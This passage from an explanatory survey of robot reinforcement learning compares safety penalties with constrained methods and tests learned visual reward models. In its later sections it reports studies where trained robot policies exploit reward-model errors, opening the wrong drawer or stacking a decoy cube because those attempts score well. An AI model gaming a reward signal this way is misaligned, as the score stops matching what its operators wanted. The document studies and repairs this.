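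These physical measurements apply to the policy and the filter together. No one tested the reach-only reward on a person, and the paper reports no physical trials without the filter. The participants were also told to be careful, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. In a separate test of 30 physical reaches, only half ended within 1 cm of the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute the errors partly to differences between the simulated and real robot and partly to the filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target.

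### Forces on simulated patients

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar conflict between return and force. The task is to roll a motionless person from front to back without twisting the spine, as a medic might do with a wounded soldier. The policy chooses two places on the simulated body and the forces to apply there. The simulation has no robot arm. The reward penalises high force, fast rolling, lifting the body and bending the spine.

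The researchers retrained the policy without individual reward terms. Removing the force penalty raised the return, but the policy used far more force to obtain it. They describe this result but give no figures. Part of the increase in return may be automatic, since leaving out a penalty raises the total even if the behaviour stays the same, but the extra force shows that the behaviour also changed.

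The paper does give figures for another penalty, which discourages the body from turning sideways on the ground as it rolls. The table compares results with and without this penalty, averaged over 100 runs on each of five simulated bodies, with the rest of the reward unchanged.

| Measure | Full reward | Without the turning penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 264.8 | 276.3 |
| Force | 227 N | 247 N |
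| Completed rolls | 85.3% | 69.7% |
| Completed within safety limits | 70.2% | 65.0% |

The return rose by 4% while every other measure got worse, so someone who saw only the learning curve for return would have chosen the wrong policy.

A success rate that ignores the spine can also hide the problem. A baseline that applied a constant strong push, with no learning, completed 79.7% of the rolls, only 6 percentage points fewer than the trained policy. But it never stayed within the safety limits, and it twisted the spine by as much as 27°, compared with a limit of 10°.

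These results all come from simulated bodies, and the forces are those the policy commanded, not forces measured on a person. The paper states that tests on people would first require formal safety guarantees, which a weighted penalty does not provide.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

One response to these problems is to remove safety from the weighted sum and make it a constraint, a limit that the policy has to respect. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies that follow written instructions, gives two reasons: the result of a fixed penalty is sensitive to the weight the engineer chooses, and if the task reward is large enough, training can still favour an attempt that breaks the safety limit, as with the 60 N contact worth 490 points.

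In the standard form, the robot receives a cost c at each step as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 when the contact force is too high and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that does the following:

maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

subject to the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d

The engineer chooses the limit d. A common way to solve the problem combines the two lines into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

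expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the penalty weight. The difference from an ordinary penalty is that the algorithm adjusts λ during training. After each batch of attempts it applies a rule such as:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty gets heavier. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

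Suppose an engineer allows at most 1% of handovers to exceed 50 N, so d = 0.01, and sets η to 10. With λ at 0, the policy ignores force, and 52% of handovers exceed the limit. The update raises λ by 10 × (0.52 − 0.01) = 5.1. If the rate then falls to 13%, λ rises by another 1.2. Once the rate reaches 0.2%, λ falls by 0.08 per update, which lets the arm move a little faster again.

The main advantage for the engineer is that d has a meaning outside the reward function. A safety officer could check a requirement of "no more than 1% of handovers above 50 N", but not "a force weight of 2". A constraint states the tolerance directly. In the earlier pick-and-place example, the engineer instead needed a penalty of about 1,388 points to express a tolerance of one collision in 100 attempts, and that penalty would change if any other reward in the sum changed.

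The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the method also does not have to raise a penalty toward infinity to enforce the limit, because the multiplier accumulates a correction for as long as a violation persists. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero and expresses the whole task as constraints, so the engineer has no weights to tune but still has to choose the limits.

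### Experiments with constraints

In the handover study, a tuned penalty did better than constraints. Mulkana and colleagues trained the same simulated arm with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable multiplier to SAC, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each update to keep the expected cost within its limit. All the methods received the same observations.

| Method | Success | Over 50 N | Mean force | Time per handover |
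|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned reward | 87.2% | 0.20% | 9.9 N | 0.50 s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 0.20% | 14.8 N | 1.08 s |
| CPO | 33.3% | 2.41% | 6.1 N | 0.35 s |

SAC-Lagrangian was as safe as the tuned reward by this measure, but it succeeded far less often and took twice as long. The violation rates are rough. The paper also counts one violation in 1,000 episodes for each, or 0.1%, which doesn't match the rates it reports. Averaging over the five training runs may explain the difference.

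The comparison also favours the penalty, because Mulkana and colleagues selected the best of several reward functions but describe no similar search over settings for the constrained methods. The comparisons between automated and human-written rewards have the same problem, since one side had more attempts. The result shows that a carefully tuned penalty can beat a constraint with less tuning, but not which would perform better with equal tuning.

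*MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of enforcing constraints on simulated robot hands. The five tasks include grasping and moving an object while keeping the joints and fingers out of unsafe positions. The paper limits both the total cost of an episode and the highest cost at any single step, because a limit on the total alone would allow a single severe violation if the rest of the episode were safe.

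A maximum is awkward to use in training, because the algorithms work with sums over time. Zhou and colleagues therefore record the highest cost so far and count only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. If the costs in four steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the maximum of 0.9.

Their method, also called MDPO, first updates the policy to earn more reward, then corrects it to reduce both kinds of cost while changing it as little as possible. Each cost has its own coefficient, which rises when that cost is above its target and falls when it is below, much like λ. They compared the method with a standard Lagrangian method and two others, all of which they adapted to handle both limits. They did three training runs per setting.

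MDPO generally kept the total cost below or close to its limit. It succeeded about as often as the other methods or more often, with the clearest advantage on the harder tasks that involve moving the whole arm as well as the hand. Some of the other methods met the limit on the total but still had many unsafe individual steps. MDPO had the same problem when Zhou and colleagues removed its limit on single steps.

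The experiment supports using more than one limit, but it does not test whether constraints are better than a tuned penalty, because none of the methods used an ordinary reward with fixed safety weights. Zhou and colleagues also ran the grasping policy on a physical arm and hand. They report that it grasped the object successfully, but do not give the number of trials or any force measurements.

### Where constraints fall short

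An adjustable multiplier has to rise before it has much effect, and the policy can break the limit in the meantime. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on walking robots, suggests this delay as one reason why constrained methods still violate their limits during training. In MDPO, the coefficient for total cost starts near zero, has a maximum of 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.003 per update. Even if the cost were always at least twice its target, the coefficient would need about 167 updates to reach the maximum. Violations during this time do no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot could damage itself repeatedly.

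Raising the multiplier faster can instead make the policy overcautious, because the multiplier keeps growing until the policy meets the limit and can overshoot. The multiplier then falls, and the violations return. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists these oscillations and sensitivity to settings among the known weaknesses of Lagrangian methods. The engineer has to tune how quickly the penalty weight changes instead of tuning the weight itself.

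ShieldVLA also notes that these methods limit only the expected cost. An average of one hard contact per 100 handovers can satisfy the constraint, but that contact still hurts someone. As with a penalty, the engineer also has to think of each quantity in advance, since a limit on contact force does not prevent a motor from overheating.

Some recent systems keep an ordinary penalty but scale it to a physical limit. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) divides the contact force by the maximum allowed for the current task before calculating the penalty. A force of 18 N is 90% of the limit for a part that tolerates 20 N and 30% for one that tolerates 60 N. The same weights can therefore work for every training task, although someone still has to choose them.

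*GentleHumanoid* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to touch people and objects gently, penalizes a force only when it exceeds the safety threshold by more than 10 N. This margin is meant to keep the policy from becoming too conservative. It works like the threshold that let a drone learn to pick up objects despite a heavy penalty on abrupt commands. Because the penalty does not discourage forces up to 10 N above the safety threshold, it cannot enforce a strict safety limit by itself.

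## Tests of reward models learned from images and video

A visual reward model, like the one in Robo-Dopamine, scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and usually a written instruction, so nobody has to write a formula or supply the exact position of every object. Training policies on such a model helps show whether the many problems with hand-written rewards come from writing them by hand or from optimizing any imperfect score. If optimization is the cause, policies will exploit the model's mistakes too. Experiments from 2026 show that reward models can make training on physical robots much easier, but also that policies exploit them.

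### How the models learn to score

The classifier in HIL-SERL is a simple visual reward model, but it covers only one task and needs new examples for each new task. More general models start from a vision-language model, a network that already relates images to text, and train it further on robot videos. Frames from successful demonstrations can be labeled automatically by their position in the video, so the third of eight frames gets a progress score of 3/8. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way, and a model trained only on successes can do well by scoring later frames higher whatever the robot does.

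*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons between videos to the training of a reward model, also called Robometer. The model estimates the progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Comparisons need no progress labels, so the model can learn from failed attempts. The training set has more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. Some comparisons pair a success with a failure or with a video of another task. Others pair a video with a copy that partly runs backward, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

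Adding comparisons to the progress labels made the model much better at ranking attempts in scenes outside the training data. Kendall's tau between its final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed attempts.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score each attempt once, at its end, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The paper creates examples of failure and partial success from videos of successful attempts, either by changing the instruction or by cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction changes to cleaning the pot, and a partial success when it changes to putting the pepper on a shelf. Without these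 artificial examples, the average error of the paper's smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

Shortened or relabelled videos of successes never show a robot dropping anything, so *DenseReward* generates physical failures in a simulator. A program turns off collision avoidance so that the arm hits something, shifts the grasp so that the gripper closes on air, or twists the gripper while it carries the object, so that the object falls. The label rises as the arm reaches, grasps, lifts, moves and places the object, and it declines after a failure. In some videos the arm recovers from a collision, and the label rises again.

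DenseReward had an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.131 when its training data contained no failures. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.230 on the same test. That comparison favours DenseReward because the test labels follow its rules for how progress rises and falls, which the other models never learned.

### What the models replace in robot training

All three teams tested their reward models on physical robot arms with the same algorithm, DSRL. DSRL leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it, since different noise leads to different movements.

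| Reward model | Task | Before training | After training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Put a bowl on the table | 20% | 85% | 55% with RoboReward |
| Robometer | Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | 20% | 70% | 20% with RoboReward |
| RoboReward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% with human labels |
| RoboReward | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with human labels |
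| DenseReward | Stack cups | low | 80% | 60% without the model |
| DenseReward | Put a ball in a basket | low | 70% | 40% without the model |

Each policy had 20 test attempts in the first four rows and only 10 in the last two, so DenseReward's gains are two and three extra successes.

The models replace different parts of the engineer's work. RoboReward replaces the person who judges each attempt. Robometer replaces both that person and the shaping terms, because it scores progress during the attempt and ends the episode when it detects success. With Robometer, a person only has to reset the scene. DenseReward replaces only the shaping terms.

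On the physical arm, DenseReward's reward at each step is −1 + score, except on the step that completes the task, when it is the score alone. A robot that hovers at a score of 0.95 receives −0.05 per step, so hovering lowers its total reward. Robometer's reward has the same form. A network supplies the score, but an engineer still had to choose the form of the reward.

Robometer's lead over RoboReward partly reflects how Liang and colleagues used the models. They ran RoboReward on individual frames during the attempt, although its developers had trained it to judge whole attempts. They also found that RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

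Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. This suggests choosing a model by its average error, although that average doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the model makes, and a policy may learn to exploit just one kind during training.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Some reward model failures are easy to detect by checking the policy's success rate. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on the scores of an unadapted vision-language model received more and more predicted reward but never completed its task.

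In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that this check misses. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm while the drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm did not complete the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. The policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%.

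They then trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run. At the end of each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability of success, and this estimate was the reward. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's completion signal, which was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy. The first and last rows are averages of five runs, and the others are averages of three.

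| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published step-by-step reward | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in every run with a reward model. Under the true signal, they rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The task, policy and algorithm were the same, so the reward caused the difference. The increase was not apparent from the success rate, which rose from 17% to 27% under Robometer.

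The effect carried over to a physical arm. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the simulator-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 attempts per condition. The original policy succeeded in 10.8% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%. After training on Robometer the figures were 17.5% and 24.2%, and after training on the true signal they were 20.0% and 10.0%. It is fairly clear that the policy trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the one trained on the true signal, but the size of the 14.2-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

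### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, an engineer would normally test whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer reached 0.850 on the original policy's attempts in simulation, which looks good.

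The figure mixes two kinds of failure. In 352 of the 424 failed attempts the arm opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer told these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. In the other 72 it opened the wrong drawer, and there the AUROC was only 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

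Easy failures outnumber hard ones almost five to one, so they hide the reward model's weakness on the hard ones. Training then makes the failures that score well more common.

Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts under different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell to almost zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named, and RoboReward made the same error.

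### Which outcomes become more common

A short derivation explains why success and wrong-object failures rose together. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the original policy produces a rollout τ, let π(τ) be its probability after training, and let r(τ) be its score. Suppose training seeks a high average score but also pays a price for moving away from the original policy:

maximize Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ) / π₀(τ)]

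The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(τ) must therefore be the same number for every rollout:

r(τ) − β log[π(τ) / π₀(τ)] − β = constant

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ) / β) / Z

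where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rollout's old probability is multiplied by the exponential of its scaled score. When β is large, so that the policy changes only a little, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of an outcome then changes by a factor of about

1 + (mean score of that outcome − mean score of all rollouts) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of all rollouts. It does not have to score above success.

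The following example uses invented numbers close to those of the drawer task. Rollouts with the same outcome get the same score, and β is 0.4.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.4) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.65 | 5.08 | 37% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.60 | 4.48 | 24% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 1.65 | 39% |

The average score before training is 0.35. The reward model scores success highest, but wrong-drawer attempts also score above average because most attempts are poor. Training therefore makes both outcomes more common and the other failures less common. If the reward model gave wrong-drawer attempts a score of 0.10, their share would fall to 8% and the success rate would reach 45%.

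If opening the wrong drawer scored 0.70, slightly more than success, the outcome would depend on how far training went. At β = 0.4, success would still rise to 34%, but at β = 0.02 it would fall to 10% and the policy would open the wrong drawer 90% of the time. Luo and colleagues saw a similar drop in success in a restricted version of the task, in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In two runs with the algorithm GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts. By the end of both runs, the policy opened the wrong drawer in more than 50 of the 64 attempts.

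The formula only approximates ordinary training, because it reweights behaviour the policy already has, whereas PPO can also create new behaviour. When applied to the original policy's attempts, the formula predicted that Robometer would raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For some other rewards, the predicted gain in success was about twice the measured gain, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

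### Predictions made before training

The rule needs only the original policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In a second simulated task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it picked up, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the red cube rather than failing to stack anything. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the red cube.

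Robometer happened to score stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions. With a nearly red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. The team therefore predicted more wrong stacks, and these rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. The team predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. They also fell to zero, again as predicted, in a third setup that mixed nearly red and blue decoys.

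The swapped arrangement shows that the choice of comparison matters. Wrong stacks from the first position averaged about 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts there. An engineer who applied the drawer rule would have expected an increase that did not occur. Using the rule requires some knowledge of which behaviours the policy performs at the expense of others.

Running this check before training takes little work. Someone runs the original policy 120 to 512 times, labels the outcomes and compares the average scores. The prediction held in all nine studies in which the team fine-tuned the whole policy, and they had made seven of the nine predictions before training. On videos from the physical arm, Robometer also scored wrong-object failures higher than successes, with averages of 0.59 and 0.34, compared with 0.10 overall. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the check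 requires someone to think of the wrong object as a category, which an engineer can overlook here just as when writing a reward.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

The team's fix removes the score an attempt earns by moving an object the instruction does not name. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the recorded states, puts the other drawers or the decoy cube back where they started, renders the images again and scores them with the same reward model. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if it opened nothing. On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes stayed at about 0.6.

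Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, less than half the rate of policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

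Two control experiments show that the repair depends on resetting the objects. Rendering the images a second time without the reset did not fix the problem. Training with a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another drawer moved more than 1 mm, reduced success to 25 of 512 attempts. The original policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successful attempts.

The method needs a simulator that can reset one object without changing the others, so it cannot directly score training on a physical robot. It would also produce misleading images for tasks that require the robot to move an unnamed object out of the way.

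### Withholding reward when the match is poor

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, try to reduce false rewards by ignoring uncertain scores. Their model learns from ordinary unlabelled videos to judge whether two short clips show the same stage of a movement. For a new task it needs one successful demonstration, which a program cuts into overlapping clips with progress values from 0 to 1. During training, the model compares the robot's last few frames with every clip and finds the best match. Each clip has a threshold for how good a match must be. The reward is

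1 if the match passes its threshold and its progress value is higher than any reached so far, and 0 otherwise

A robot that stands still or moves back and forth earns nothing after its first advance, so it cannot collect points as the circling bicycle did. However, the reward depends on the number of advances, not their size. Going straight from 0.2 to 0.8 earns one point, while stopping at 0.4 and 0.6 on the way earns three, so the reward may favour following the demonstration closely.

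Yang and colleagues tested the reward on a physical two-armed robot, again using DSRL. The table gives successes out of 30 after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

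The folding result resembles earlier comparisons of sparse and dense rewards. On the handover, Robometer did worse than the plain success signal, which shows that an unreliable dense score can do harm. However, RARM had the advantage of a demonstration for each task, and Robometer did far better in its own developers' tests.

One test of the threshold compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding. An attempt earned a point each time a model's estimate of progress reached a new high. The failed attempt earned half as many points as the successful one under RARM and 88% as many under Robometer. Without the threshold, RARM gave the failed attempt 1.89 times as many points as the successful one. The test covered only this pair of attempts, but in simulation the policies also did worse without the threshold.

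A threshold helps when the robot does something unfamiliar. But opening the drawer above the correct one looks so much like the demonstration that it could pass as a good match, so the method may not prevent the failure that Luo and colleagues found. The RARM paper also lists repetitive tasks as a weakness, because the same image can belong to several stages.

### Written and learned rewards compared

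The drawer experiments suggest that the basic problem is optimizing an imperfect score, whatever its source, but that some scores are riskier than others. The best result without a repair came from the true completion signal, a hand-written formula with a single division. It worked because the simulator measures how far the middle drawer is open. However, this reward has no penalty for pulling out the upper drawer, and the share of all attempts, including successful ones, that pulled it out by more than 20 mm rose by about 5 percentage points. Under Robometer, that share rose by about 16 points.

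Anyone who can read the code can check a written reward function by adding up the points it would give to a few imagined attempts. People cannot do this for a network with billions of parameters, so they can only test it on examples. But labelling a video as showing the wrong drawer takes no programming, so an operator who cannot read a reward function could still help test a reward model.

Written and learned rewards also tend to fail differently. A written reward applies the same rule every time, so its typical faults are a missing quantity, a wrong weight or a condition that is too loose. A learned reward can be wrong about one object or camera angle and right about the next, and its mistakes favour attempts that look like success. Writing the instruction also becomes part of designing a learned reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models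 can score the same attempt differently when someone rephrases the instruction. Liang and colleagues found that Robometer's progress score for making coffee stalled with a brief instruction and rose steadily with a detailed one.

Reward models that rely on cameras, such as Robometer, have no direct information about contact force or grip firmness, so they may miss a problem until the object slips or breaks. A hand-designed reward term can use force sensor readings, as in the handover experiments with the UR3e arm.

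An engineer can usually correct a written reward by changing a line and training again, and can see exactly what changed, but has to repeat the work for each new task. Correcting a learned reward takes new data. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts. In runs from a different starting policy, using the classifier as the only reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score raised success by 15.5 points, so adding the large model to the small one gave no measurable benefit.

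That classifier works only for one drawer task. For general reward models, the team suggests training on more videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. If this works, one correction could improve training on many tasks. Until then, every task that relies on the same model may share its fault.
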